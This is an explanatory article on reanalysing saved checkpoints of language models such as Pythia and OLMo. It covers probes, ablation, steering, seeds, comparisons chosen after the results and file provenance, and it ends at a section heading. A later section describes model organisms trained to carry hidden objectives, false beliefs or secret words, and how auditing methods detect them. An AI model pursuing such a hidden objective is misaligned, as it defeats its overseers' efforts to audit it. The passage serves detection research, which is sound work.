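# Reanalysing saved model checkpoints in interpretability research: reuse, provenance and comparisons chosen after the results

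## Saved checkpoints and what can be asked of them

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what a neural network has learned and how it arrives at its outputs. A network consists of a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. At each step of training, the training program feeds in a batch of data, measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly. From time to time it also saves the current weights to disk, and each saved copy is called a checkpoint. A run is the training of one model from start to finish, and it may leave behind a single checkpoint or several hundred.

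Engineers save checkpoints mostly so they can resume training after a crash. Interpretability researchers also use weights from the middle of training to study when a model picked up an ability, or whether two runs ended up with the same internal mechanisms, without training anything themselves. Diehl Martinez, Africa and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Research*, cite a figure of 4,830 A100 GPU-hours for training Pythia-1B, a small model by current standards, whereas anyone can download the finished weights in minutes.

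### What the file holds

Inkawhich (2018) distinguishes saving a model to run it from saving it to resume training in the PyTorch tutorial *Saving and Loading Models*. Running a model requires only its weights, which PyTorch keeps in a dictionary that maps each layer's name to its table of numbers. Resuming training also requires the state of the optimizer, the rule that uses measured error to change the weights. Common optimizers such as Adam keep two running averages for every weight, which is consistent with Inkawhich's remark that a full checkpoint is often two to three times as large as the model alone.

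Continuing a training run faithfully requires still more saved state. According to Hugging Face's *Trainer features*, the documentation of a popular training program, the program restores the optimizer, the scheduler (which sets the step size over time) and the state of the random-number generators. If somebody saved only the model, the optimizer restarts from scratch, and training continues without an error but is no longer the same run. This is common because, according to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, uploading a checkpoint to the company's public Hub leaves out the optimizer state by default.

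Neither sort of file contains the code that defines the model, so the user must build the empty network before loading the weights into it. Even PyTorch's option to save an "entire model" stores only a path to that code, and Inkawhich warns that such files can break after someone reorganises the project. Also missing are the training data, their order, and the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the network computes from a particular input. A researcher who wants the activations has to switch the model to evaluation mode and run it again on some text. Otherwise, layers that randomly silence units during training will keep doing so, and the measurements will vary between runs.

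Hugging Face's program can keep every checkpoint, only the most recent few, or only the one with the best score on a chosen metric. If only the best checkpoint was kept, researchers can't use it to trace how the model developed during training, and its score was selected as the best of several.

### Pythia, PolyPythias and OLMo

A checkpoint suite is a published set of training runs with their intermediate checkpoints. Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, is the one readers will meet most often. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained language models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and saved 154 checkpoints of each. The first is from step 0, when the weights are still random. The next ten are at powers of two from step 1 to step 512, and the rest are at every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to step 143,000. Each step used 2,097,152 tokens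 (words or pieces of words), so these later checkpoints are about 2.1 billion tokens apart, and the suite won't show anything that appears and disappears between two of them.

All eight sizes went through the same data in the same order. EleutherAI also published a script that reconstructs the batch at every step. If the 410M and the 12B model differ at step 20,000, the reason can't be that one of them had read different text. (The group trained the whole suite twice, once on the Pile, a collection of about 300 billion tokens of mostly English text, and once on a version of it without near-duplicates. The order is the same within each copy.)

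Biderman and colleagues used saved checkpoints to study, for example, when the frequency of a term in the training data begins to correlate with a model's accuracy on questions involving that term. In models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, the correlation appeared after step 65,000, about 45% of the way through training. Testing only the final weights would have revealed the correlation without showing when it emerged.

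The main weakness of the design is that each model size was trained only once on each copy of the data. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as its initial weights or the order of its data. Researchers also use the word for a run that differs from others only in those choices. The original Pythia models all used seed 1234. If researchers find something odd in Pythia-410M, they can't tell from that run alone whether it is true of models of this size or only of this model.

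van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, filled the gap for the small models. They trained nine new seeds at each of five sizes (14M, 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M), which makes 45 runs and about 7,000 new checkpoints. Together with the originals there are now ten seeds per size. They stopped at 410M because of the cost, so for the larger Pythia models the problem stands.

In PolyPythias, a new seed changes both the initial weights and the training sequences. The training software shuffles whole documents before packing them into fixed-length sequences, so runs with different seeds see different sequences, not just the same ones in a different order. EleutherAI's model card for *pythia-160m-seed1* lists six extra runs at 160M that can help separate the two effects. Three vary only the data order, and three vary only the initial weights.

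Changing the seed has little effect on average accuracy, but two runs with nearly the same score can get quite different questions right. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. On multiple-choice questions it settled at around 0.5. They also looked for outliers, defined as runs whose final accuracy on a task was more than two standard deviations from the mean for their size. They found two, seeds 3 and 4 of the 410M model, which were also the runs whose training loss had spiked. With ten runs per size this is a rough rule, and they call it a heuristic, but the agreement with the loss curves makes it more believable.

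The Hugging Face Hub stores each Pythia checkpoint as a branch of a Git repository, and users select one by a name such as "step3000". That name is only a label, so someone still has to check that it matches the checkpoint. The model card for EleutherAI's *Pythia-70M* links to evaluation results for every model, sorted by step. According to the card, EleutherAI retrained an early version of the suite, which is still online, to fix inconsistent settings.

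Optimizer states used to be harder to get. In a project description copied in March 2025 by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, EleutherAI offered them only for the final step and asked people to write in for the rest. It now provides them at all 154 steps for at least one small run, in *Pythia-31M-seed7 GPT-NeoX Checkpoints*. Optimizer states let researchers resume training partway through and change something. In one such experiment, Biderman and colleagues retrained the last 7% and the last 21% of some runs with most masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones, and found that measured gender bias fell.

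The OLMo suites, from the Allen Institute for AI, are the other well-known family. EleutherAI counts OLMo among the projects that Pythia inspired. Diehl Martinez and colleagues write that both families have public weights and intermediate checkpoints, but that neither records activations or gradients (the direction and size of the correction for each weight) by default during training.

### The measurements

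Most interpretability results on checkpoints come from a handful of techniques, all of which read or change the network's activations. These are the vectors, or lists of numbers, that the network computes for each input token at each layer.

A **probe** is a small classifier trained to read some property from the activations, say whether a word is a noun. The version in *PolyPythias* shows the steps well. For each token $x$, van der Wal and colleagues take the vectors $\mathbf{h}_l(x)$ from all $L$ layers and blend them into one,

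$$\mathbf{h}(x) = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \alpha_l\, \mathbf{h}_l(x),$$

and the probe turns the blend into a probability for each label. They fit the mixing weights $\alpha_l$ and the probe together. The catch is that a probe can learn to map even random vectors to the right labels, if nothing restrains it. So they add a penalty that keeps the probe simple, and they use the checkpoint at step 0 as a baseline for how compactly a probe can encode the labels, since at that point the network has learned nothing. On most tasks the probes improved from around step 1,000, rose quickly until about step 10,000 and then levelled off, with similar curves across seeds.

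A successful probe shows that a model contains the information, but not that the model uses it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace a wave of probing studies between 2016 and 2019 and caution that researchers still need to think hard about what they can conclude from the presence of information.

**Ablation** tests directly whether a model uses a particular part of its network. The researcher disables that part, for instance by replacing its output with zeros or its average value, and checks how the model's answers change. If accuracy drops sharply, the part mattered for those inputs. If nothing changes, the part may be idle, or another part may have compensated for its loss.

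**Activation patching** is more targeted. Researchers run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", and copy the activation at one location from the first run into the second. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, that location carries the information about the country.

**Steering** means adding a fixed vector to the activations while the model generates text. A typical vector is the average difference between the activations on polite text and on rude text. If the output becomes more polite, the vector has some causal effect on that behaviour.

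A **sparse autoencoder** is a separate network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary of directions. Researchers hope that each entry stands for one thing a person can recognise. Barez and colleagues report that by mid-2024 researchers could extract features this way from models with billions of parameters. However, a sparse autoencoder has its own random seed, and the survey lists features that are unstable from seed to seed among the method's problems. Researchers who use one in a reanalysis therefore have to keep track of two trained objects, the original model and the autoencoder.

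In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), Naomi Saphra points out that an intervention puts the model in a state it may not be robust to, and that the neat pattern a researcher then sees may be caused by the intervention itself. She advises running any analysis on several intermediate checkpoints as well as the last, because an appealing explanation of the finished model often looks different once one knows how the pattern arose.

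### Reproducing, asking anew and re-scoring

People who say they are "reusing checkpoints" may be doing quite different things.

Researchers may reuse saved checkpoints to reproduce an old result. For example, they might load the same PolyPythias checkpoints, train the same probes on the same text and check whether they get the same scores. If the scores differ, the cause is probably the code, the software versions or a mix-up of files. Matching scores show that the calculation was sound, but they add no new evidence about language models in general, because they come from the same training runs.

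Researchers may use saved checkpoints to investigate a new question, as Pythia's developers intended. Van der Wal and colleagues cite a study that followed circuits, small groups of components that together do one job, by taking new measurements of the Pythia checkpoints without any new training runs. It found that several circuits emerged between 2 and 10 billion tokens of training, whatever the size of the model.

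Researchers may instead re-score stored outputs without loading the model. They can calculate the agreement between seeds from a file with each model's answer to each question, but not from a file with only the average accuracies, so their options depend on what the first team kept. Diehl Martinez and colleagues designed their training framework, Pico, to save material for later analysis. At regular intervals it stores activations and gradients, the batch of text they came from and any evaluation results the user asked for. By default, the activations come from whichever batch the training has reached. Activations from different steps then differ in the text as well as in the model, so a change between them is hard to interpret. Pico can also record activations on one fixed batch throughout, which is better for later comparisons but takes considerably more storage and computing time.

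### Exploratory, confirmatory and post hoc

Suppose a researcher takes seeds 1 to 3 of Pythia-160M and trains a part-of-speech probe on each of the twelve layers at steps 10,000 and 143,000. Between the two steps, accuracy hardly changes at most layers, but it drops at layer 9 in all three seeds. She had no expectations about layer 9 before she saw these results.

Her analysis so far is exploratory, meaning that it searches for a hypothesis. The comparison she now wants to report, early against late at layer 9, is post hoc, meaning that she chose it after seeing the results it concerns. Neither term is a criticism, since looking at plots is a good way to find hypotheses. But she can't also use the numbers from seeds 1 to 3 to test the hypothesis, because looking at twelve layers made it more likely that at least one would look interesting by chance.

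For a confirmatory analysis, she needs to fix a hypothesis beforehand and test it on evidence that did not suggest it. She could write down that accuracy at layer 9 will fall by at least two points between those two steps in at least five of seeds 4 to 9, and only then open those six runs, which could contradict the prediction.

Saphra and her coauthors had found that text classifiers trained from different seeds fell into separate clusters, and they suspected that each run gets trapped in its own region. Another possible explanation was that one cluster simply held slower runs that would eventually move to the other. They went back to several checkpoints saved during training. Models near the centre of either cluster became more firmly attached to it over time, as their explanation required, while some others did cross to the better cluster. The extra checkpoints could have contradicted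 their explanation, so the analysis did test it. But these checkpoints seem to have come from the same runs that prompted the explanation, which makes them weaker evidence than new runs would have been.

Reusing a published suite saves a researcher from training new models, but unlike with a new run, she may already know part of the outcome when she chooses a comparison. EleutherAI has posted evaluation results for all the PolyPythias models, and anyone who has read the paper knows which two of the ten 410M runs went wrong. If she then tests whether probes do better on stable runs than on unstable ones, she already knows which runs belong in each group and how they scored. Even if she excludes seeds 3 and 4 as defective, which seems reasonable, she makes that decision knowing the results.

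## Deciding whether to reuse a checkpoint or train again

One drawback of reusing a published suite is that researchers already know some of the results. They often accept this because training again can cost thousands of times more. But researchers can't answer some questions from saved weights, however carefully they measure them, and it's better to find that out before starting the analysis.

### What reuse saves

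Passing one token forward through a model takes about two arithmetic operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Training takes about six, because working out the correction for every weight costs roughly twice as much as the forward pass. Pythia-410M has about 405 million weights and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so one run takes

$$6 \times (4.05 \times 10^{8}) \times (3.0 \times 10^{11}) \approx 7.3 \times 10^{20} \text{ operations.}$$

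Suppose a researcher wants to pass a million tokens of text through all 154 checkpoints of that run. She needs

$$2 \times (4.05 \times 10^{8}) \times 10^{6} \times 154 \approx 1.2 \times 10^{17} \text{ operations,}$$

which is nearly 6,000 times less. The number of weights cancels out of the ratio, so the answer is the same for every size of Pythia.

Pythia-1B took 4,830 A100-hours to train, so the 410M run should have taken about 1,900 (probably more, since small models tend to use the hardware less efficiently). At the same speed, the forward passes take about 20 minutes, and downloading the checkpoints may take as long.

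Checkpoints take up little storage compared with their activations. At two bytes per number, one Pythia-410M checkpoint takes about 0.8 GB and all 154 take about 125 GB. The model has 24 layers with 1,024 activations per token at each, so a million tokens produce about 49 GB of activations per checkpoint, or 7.6 TB over the whole run. It's usually better to delete the activations after fitting the probe.

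The saving shrinks for methods that change one component of the network at a time, because each component needs its own forward pass. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) searched for circuits in the Pythia checkpoints using a method whose number of passes doesn't grow with model size. They still left out the 6.9B and 12B models because of the compute required.

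Published weights also let every researcher study the same model. If two groups each train a model and get different results, differences between the models may be the reason. Following the original recipe doesn't rule this out, since an attempt to reproduce Pythia-2.8B bit for bit failed. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt a model with a hidden objective, using a different base model and a simpler training method. Two prompting techniques that had sometimes exposed the original model's objective barely worked on the new one.

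Reusing checkpoints also lets later researchers compare their results with earlier ones. Tigges and colleagues gave the Pythia models sentences in which one of two names appears twice, such as "When Anna and Tom left the office, Tom gave the keys to". The right continuation is the name that appears once, Anna. An attention head is a unit that moves information from one token's position to another. They found that the heads that do this task emerge between roughly 2 and 8 billion tokens into training. Two years later, in *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) followed one head in Pythia-160M that lowers the model's score for the repeated name. It does almost nothing at step 2,000 (4.2 billion tokens) and is strongly active at step 3,000 (6.3 billion tokens), which agrees with the earlier result. If the two results had disagreed, the first thing to check would have been whether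 both groups had loaded the same one of Pythia's two versions. If they had, a difference between the models could not have explained the disagreement.

### Othello-GPT: a new answer from old weights

Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, a small language model with eight layers, for *Emergent World Representations* (2022). Its training text consisted only of lists of moves in the board game Othello, and each of its 60 tokens stands for a square where a player can put a disc. The version relevant here was trained on random legal moves. The training data included no description of the board or of the rule that a disc changes colour when the opponent traps it.

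Li and colleagues tested whether the model represented the board anyway by training probes to predict from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Probes with a hidden layer did very well, but linear probes, which can only take a weighted sum of the activations, did badly. The team concluded that the model represented the board non-linearly.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the released weights but changed the labels from "black" and "white" to "mine" for the discs of the player whose turn it was and "yours" for the opponent's. With the old labels, accuracy at the best layer had been 75.0% for a linear probe and 98.7% for a probe with a hidden layer. A linear probe with the new labels reached 99.6%.

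The size of the jump makes sense given what "black" means. A disc is black if it is mine on an odd move or yours on an even move. To get from "mine" to "black", a probe has to combine whose disc it is with whether the move is odd or even, which no weighted sum can do, though one hidden layer is enough. Empty squares are labelled the same way in both schemes, and about half the squares are empty on average over a game. A linear probe that found all of those and guessed the colour of the rest would therefore score about 75%, which is the highest the old probe reached.

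Even with 99.6% accuracy, a further test is useful because the result is still open to interpretation. Chance isn't a serious worry, since luck wouldn't raise a probe's accuracy from 75% to 99.6% on a thousand new games. But anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate one set of labels into the other, and Nanda and colleagues had arrived at the tidier set by exploring the model. Their probe, like any probe, also left open whether the model uses that information when it chooses a move.

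So they steered the model and watched its moves. To turn one of "your" discs into "mine", they added the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the activations at every layer:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, p_{\text{mine}},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the push. If the model uses this direction, its predictions should now be the legal moves of the altered board. They tried this on 1,000 positions. In each they took the model's top $N$ predictions, where $N$ is the number of legal moves on the altered board, and counted wrong moves and missing ones. Without the push there were 2.72 errors on average, and with it 0.10. Li and colleagues' method, which needed several rounds of optimisation, had left 0.12. Removing a disc by pushing towards "empty" worked even better, with 0.02 errors. All of this could have failed, and in another model it did. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*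 (2023) describes Othello models of several sizes. A one-layer model played legal moves about 95% of the time, and linear probes read the board from its first layer about as well as from the first layer of bigger models, yet pushing on those directions showed that its choice of move didn't depend on them.

The board explanation is incomplete even in the eight-layer model. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30 onward, the correct moves often appear at an earlier layer than the complete board. The model may have a shortcut for crowded boards. But intervening on the board directions still worked in those late positions, with 0.11 errors, so a shortcut can't fully explain the model's moves there.

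Nanda and colleagues didn't need to train another Othello model for any of this. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, asked whether other architectures learn the board too. Those models didn't exist yet, so they had to train seven language models on the game. They report that all seven learned the layout of the board.

### Stopping early and training briefly are different

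A checkpoint from early in a long run is not equivalent to a model from a shorter run, even if both have seen the same amount of data. Training programs usually lower the learning rate, which sets how large each correction to the weights is, so that the end of a run makes only fine adjustments. A checkpoint saved at 40 billion tokens in a run planned for 160 billion comes from a period of large corrections, and lacks the fine adjustments that a run planned for 40 billion would have completed by then.

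In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) compared models trained to completion on 20 and 40 billion tokens with checkpoints taken at the same two points in a run of 160 billion. They fine-tuned each on 100,000 question-and-answer examples and tested it on the two easiest levels of MATH, a set of mathematics problems. The table gives accuracy in per cent. "One try" is a single answer, and "16 tries" counts a problem as solved if any of 16 sampled answers is right.

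| Model | General tasks | Level 1, one try | Level 1, 16 tries | Level 2, one try | Level 2, 16 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20B, finished | 46.43 | 2.75 | 17.85 | 3.36 | 15.10 |
| 20B, checkpoint | 46.07 | 2.52 | 11.44 | 1.90 | 12.64 |
| 40B, finished | 49.38 | 2.97 | 17.96 | 3.36 | 14.88 |
| 40B, checkpoint | 49.06 | 1.37 | 9.38 | 2.68 | 8.72 |

The checkpoints do worse in every column. The gap on the general tasks is only about a third of a point, which could be noise. It is much larger after fine-tuning. At 40 billion tokens, the checkpoint solves about half as many Level 1 problems in 16 tries as the finished model. All these models are poor at mathematics, so the one-try columns depend on very few correct answers and deserve less weight. Qi and colleagues attribute the gap to the unfinished learning-rate schedule and differences in how the data repeat, but their comparison doesn't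 separate the two.

Step 20,000 of Pythia-410M shows what that run looked like after 42 billion tokens, and comparing it with step 143,000 is a fair way to study how the run developed. The checkpoint is not a fair measure of what a 410M model learns from 42 billion tokens, because that requires training a model on a learning-rate schedule that ends there, or at least resuming from the checkpoint and bringing the learning rate down.

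### When the saved steps are too far apart

A large change can happen between two saved checkpoints. In Pythia-160M, the attention head that lowers the score of the repeated name directs less than 1% of its attention to the second mention of that name at step 2,000, and 85% at step 3,000. EleutherAI saved no checkpoints between those steps, so the saved checkpoints can't show how the change unfolded.

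Dahiya and Blondin were interested in this stretch of training because Pythia-160M temporarily gets worse at choosing between the two names. It starts near the 50% accuracy expected from guessing, but at step 2,000 it prefers the correct name in only 31.7% of prompts, before later recovering to nearly 100%. Its loss on ordinary text keeps falling throughout, so the dip isn't visible in the loss curve. They attribute the dip to some heads copying the repeated name to the output before the suppressing head has developed. When they transplanted the fully trained suppressing head into the model at step 2,000, accuracy rose to 68.7%.

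To see the dip in finer detail, the researchers trained a Pythia-160M from scratch with a new seed for 10,000 steps, 7% of the full run. They saved a checkpoint every 10 steps up to step 100, every 50 up to step 3,000 and every 200 after that, and found the lowest accuracy at step 2,850. The model card, *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints* (2026), compares the new model's loss on held-out text with the original's. The difference is large at step 1,000, at 0.287, but at most 0.056 from step 2,000 onward. The original model's loss fell by about 0.6 between steps 1,000 and 2,000.

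So the rerun had caught up with the original by the time of the dip, but it had developed differently before then. The official model's lowest saved point is at step 2,000, and its true minimum can't be inferred from the rerun's, which is at step 2,850. The internal measurements also differ. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced the output of the copying heads with an average output, the gap between the model's scores for the right and the wrong name improved by 0.80 in the official model but only 0.18 in the rerun. The effect has the same direction in both, and the rerun confirms that the dip is smooth and not the result of one bad checkpoint, but the two runs give quite different estimates of the effect's strength.

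If the optimizer state for step 1,000 is available, researchers can examine training between the original run's checkpoints by resuming from that step with the same batches and saving often until step 3,000. This takes only 2,000 steps, or 1.4% of the full run. The resumed run won't match the original exactly, but it should stay much closer to it than a run with a different seed.

### Contrasts that nobody trained

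Dahiya and Blondin couldn't tell from Pythia why copying develops before suppression. Suppression may not become useful until there is something to suppress, or the training data may determine the order. Every size of Pythia model was trained on the same text, so separating these explanations requires changing the data or intervening in training.

They first trained small eight-layer models of their own on ordinary text, replacing 0%, 5%, 15% or 30% of the sequences with sentences of the two-name kind. Then they tested the models on names that had not appeared in those sentences. Without any such sentences, the main run never learned the task and ended at 28% accuracy. At 5% and 15%, accuracy dropped just below half and then recovered to about 90%, and the same happened with two further seeds. At 30% there was no dip, and the main run finished at 76%. In these models, the dip depends on how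 common such sentences are in the training data. It is less clear whether this explains the dip in Pythia, because the small models were trained on artificial sentences at rates the researchers chose.

Saved checkpoints can often partly answer a question without further training. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied the readout, the last table of weights, which turns a model's internal state into a score for each possible next token. They took Pythia-1B's state at step 1,000 for the prompt "The keys to the cabinet" and applied two readouts to it. The readout from step 1,000 scored the incorrect "is" above "are", while the one from the end of training reversed that order. So the state already contained something useful that the model's own output didn't yet show, and they showed this without training anything.

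But He and colleagues also wanted to know whether the gap depends on how fast the readout learns, which required models that differ in nothing else. They trained three 31M models from the same initial weights on the same 10 billion tokens, with the readout's learning rate at a quarter, one and four times the usual value. (A fourth run changed the length of the warm-up instead.) A higher rate made the readout develop earlier and the gap close sooner, and the final loss hardly changed. By the same rule as before, each run takes about 1.9 × 10¹⁸ operations, so all four together use about 1% of the compute of one Pythia-410M run. Many research groups have enough compute for that, but a single run per setting can't show how much the result would vary if the run were repeated.

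In other cases, existing checkpoints differ in the way the researcher wants to study but also in other ways. Pythia-1B has more than twice as many weights as Pythia-410M but only 16 layers instead of 24, so a difference between them could be due to size or to depth. Pythia and OLMo-2 differ in architecture, tokenizer and training recipe. If the same pattern appears in both families, that is good evidence that it doesn't depend on any of these details. If it appears in only one, we can't tell from the comparison which detail is responsible.

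### One run, many prompts

Running more prompts through a single checkpoint shrinks the error bars, but they measure uncertainty about that one model only.

Dahiya and Blondin checked the dip in nine of the PolyPythias runs at 160M, including the six that vary only the data order or only the initial weights. Accuracy fell below chance in all nine, so the dip doesn't look like an accident, but the minimum ranged from 14.7% to 36.3%. They also edited the prompts so that no name appeared twice, which improved the score gap by 1.08 on average, but by 0.58 in one run and 1.51 in another. A researcher with only one of those runs could misjudge the average improvement by nearly half.

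Claims about particular components are even riskier. Dahiya and Blondin found that the copying problem came first and suppression later in two GPT-2 models that a Stanford group had trained separately, but a different head did the suppressing in each. A claim about "the ninth head of layer 8" can therefore be right for one run without applying to another. The number of seeds a test needs depends on the size of the effect and how much runs differ. If the published suite has only one seed, as Pythia does above 410M, researchers have to either train more models or limit the claim to that one.

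### Model organisms carry marks of their training

A model organism is a model that researchers train to show some behaviour so that they can test whether their methods find it. They usually make one by fine-tuning an ordinary model on a small, concentrated set of examples. This tends to leave traces that a naturally occurring behaviour might not leave.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder and colleagues studied 33 model organisms built on seven models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had absorbed false facts from synthetic documents, some gave bad medical or financial advice, some hid a secret word, and one had developed a liking for cats from lists of numbers. The researchers ran each organism and the model it came from on 10,000 pieces of random text that had nothing to do with the behaviour. At a middle layer they averaged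 the difference between the two sets of activations at each of the first five tokens:

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{10{,}000} \sum_{x} \left( \mathbf{h}^{\text{tuned}}_j(x) - \mathbf{h}^{\text{base}}_j(x) \right).$$

The researchers translated this average into the tokens it most resembles. For a model with false beliefs about baking, these included words like "culinary". When they used the average to steer the model on unrelated questions, its answers resembled the fine-tuning data. They then gave these results to an AI agent and asked it to guess what each model had been trained for. It was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim as an agent that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times as good at identifying the details. If the topic can be recovered from how a model processes the start of random text, a method that seems to find the hidden behaviour may only be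 detecting that the model was fine-tuned on one subject.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) asked how much the training recipe matters when the behaviour stays the same. They chose three harmless quirks: false facts about cake baking, a preference for Italian food and a habit of bringing up submarines in military conversations. They trained each quirk into two models of about a billion parameters, OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B, using seven recipes. Six of these fine-tune a finished model. For the seventh, they returned to the stage of OLMo's post-training in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and added the quirk to part of the original data. Including repeats and variants, they made 61 organisms this way. They made another 96 by distillation, which means training a fresh model on the outputs of one that already has the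 quirk.

An organism that shows its quirk more often is easier to detect, so Szablewski and colleagues tuned the training until all versions of a quirk showed it about equally often. In the OLMo models this was roughly 30% of relevant prompts for the cake facts, 12% for Italian food and 77% for submarines. They then tried four interpretability methods, including the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An investigator using the oracle identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the trained organisms and 16.3% of the time in the distilled ones. The figure was 10.8% for the recipe built into OLMo's own post-training and 6.0% for distilled copies of organisms that had learned from answer pairs after normal training, which take far less compute to make. The other recipes had no stable ranking, and the easiest one to read often changed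 with the quirk or base model.

Some of this could be due to chance, so the OLMo cake organisms were retrained with two more data orders. The scores barely changed. This is only partly reassuring, because the methods mostly did badly on the cake quirk, which left little room for the scores to vary.

The two groups report different results for one remedy, mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data. Minder and colleagues found that it removes most of the trace. Szablewski and colleagues mixed in equal amounts, and in eight comparisons with the activation oracle, the quirk became harder to read in two, easier in two, and stayed about the same in four. The results may differ because Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training to keep the quirk equally strong. Minder and colleagues note that mixing sometimes stops a model from fully taking on the behaviour, and a weaker behaviour would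 leave a fainter trace.

A single published model organism is still enough to show that a method can work. Showing that it works on hidden behaviour in general requires organisms made with several training recipes, but that no longer has to mean training new ones, since Szablewski and colleagues have released all of theirs.

### Choosing a suite

A project may need several suites to answer different questions. Dahiya and Blondin used the official Pythia models for the main analysis, their own rerun for the timing, and PolyPythias to check that the dip doesn't depend on the seed. They used the two GPT-2 runs and OLMo-1B to test whether the dip happens outside Pythia. The OLMo evidence is limited, because they compared only one early checkpoint with the final one, and the early effect was 0.04, against 0.95 for the same kind of intervention in Pythia-160M.

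Tigges and colleagues say they used Pythia, rather than training their own models or using another suite, because only Pythia offered checkpoints at many sizes and in several training configurations. They left out OLMo because some of its checkpoints were missing in 2024. Reasons of this sort go out of date, and He and colleagues (2026) took 32 checkpoints each from three Pythia models and from OLMo-2-7B, which they describe as different from Pythia in architecture, tokenizer and training recipe.

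Szablewski and colleagues needed to rerun a stage of post-training with altered data, so they built mainly on OLMo2-1B, whose whole training pipeline and data are public. Pythia models would not have worked because they were only pretrained.

A researcher choosing a suite therefore needs to know what varies between its runs, how closely its checkpoints are spaced around the event of interest, how many seeds it has at the model size she wants, and whether its data and optimizer states are public. It also helps if somebody has already measured something similar on the suite. She should choose the suite before she runs the comparison, or that choice becomes post hoc too.

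### Reuse, resume or train

The order of these questions matters, since the early ones can save a lot of work on the later ones.

1. **Would the stored outputs do?** If the first team kept the model's answer to every question, the new analysis may not need the weights at all.
2. **Do the available runs contain the contrast, with nothing else changed along with it?** If they don't, train new runs, at the smallest size where the effect shows up. He and colleagues managed with 31M parameters.
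3. **Is the question about one run over time, or about models that trained for different lengths?** For one run over time, checkpoints are the right material. For different lengths, train each model to the end of its schedule. Resuming from a checkpoint and lowering the learning rate is a cheaper approximation.
4. **Are the checkpoints close enough together?** If not, look for the optimizer state and the data order. With both, resume from the last checkpoint before the event and save more often. Without them, rerun the early part with a new seed and report it as a separate run.
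5. **Does the claim go beyond this particular model?** If so, count the seeds. With too few, either train more or restrict the claim.
6. **Is it a model organism?** Then add organisms made by other recipes, including distilled ones, unless the claim is only about this one.
7. **Could a late change to the training settle the matter?** If the question is what some change in the data does, it may be enough to retrain the last part of a run, as Biderman and colleagues did with their swapped pronouns. This tests the effect of a late change, which may differ from the effect of the same change made at the start.

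If none of these calls for more training, reuse the checkpoints.

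## Recording where a checkpoint and a result came from

On the Hugging Face Hub, two branches fit the description "the final checkpoint of Pythia-70M-deduped", and the weights come in two file formats. A researcher who reuses a checkpoint therefore has to record which file she loaded, along with the code and settings behind every number she reports. This record is the provenance of her result. Keeping it takes a few lines of code during the work, but it may be impossible to reconstruct a year later.

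### Label, commit and digest

A **label** is a name that people choose, such as the branch names "main" and "step3000" on the Hub. A branch points to one state of the repository, and anyone with write access can point it to another. If a researcher gives no revision, her script loads whatever "main" points to that day. Repository names can also be reassigned. In February 2026, the names of two small Pythia models were reassigned to models trained on different data, according to *Pythia: what the released paths let us see*, a note on the website Pythia Paths.

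A **commit hash** identifies one state of a repository together with its history. Git computes it from the bottom up. It hashes every file, then writes a list of the names and hashes in each folder and hashes that list. Finally it writes a short text of the following form and hashes that too:

```
tree       hash of the top folder's list
parent     hash of the previous commit
author     name, e-mail address and time
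committer  name, e-mail address and time

message describing the change
```

A commit hash is usually 40 hexadecimal digits, of which people tend to quote the first seven. If one byte changes in any file, that file's hash changes, which changes the folder's list of hashes and then the commit hash. A new commit message or date also changes the commit hash, even if every file stays the same. So two people with the same commit hash have the same files, barring a deliberate forgery. Different commit hashes don't show that the weights differ, because the only change may have been a correction to the README.

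Git handles files as large as model weights poorly, so the Hub stores those elsewhere and puts a small text file, called a pointer, in the repository. For example, commit 2a259cd in Pythia-2.8B's repository, EleutherAI's *Adding `safetensors` variant of this model (#2)*, adds a three-line pointer to Git. The first line gives the version of the pointer format. The second, which begins `oid sha256:ab496f1c`, gives the 64-digit SHA-256 of the weights, and the third gives their size in bytes. For Hugging Face's *pythia-70m-deduped / model.safetensors*, the pointer is 134 bytes and the file it refers to is 166 MB.

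The commit hash covers the pointer file, which contains the hash of the weights, so the commit identifies the exact weights. But anyone who downloads the repository with plain Git, without its large-file extension, gets the 134-byte pointer instead of the weights.

A **content digest** depends only on a file's bytes, so it stays the same when the file is renamed or moved to another server. SHA-256 is the usual choice because nobody knows how to make two different files with the same digest, and anyone can compute it with a standard command such as `sha256sum model.safetensors`. For a fine-tuned version of the 70M model, Hugging Face's *pythia-70m-deduped_alpaca / pytorch_model.bin* gives a digest beginning e1136447, from when the Hub kept the file in Git's large-file storage. Hugging Face listed the same digest after moving the file to a newer storage system called Xet. It now also lists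 a "Xet hash", which belongs to the storage system and won't match the file's SHA-256 digest.

A digest can be used to check the copy on disk, but it doesn't show which model or step the file holds or where to get another copy. It's best to record the digest together with the label, which shows what the publisher believes the file to be, and the repository and commit where the file was.

### "main" and "step143000" in Pythia-70M-deduped

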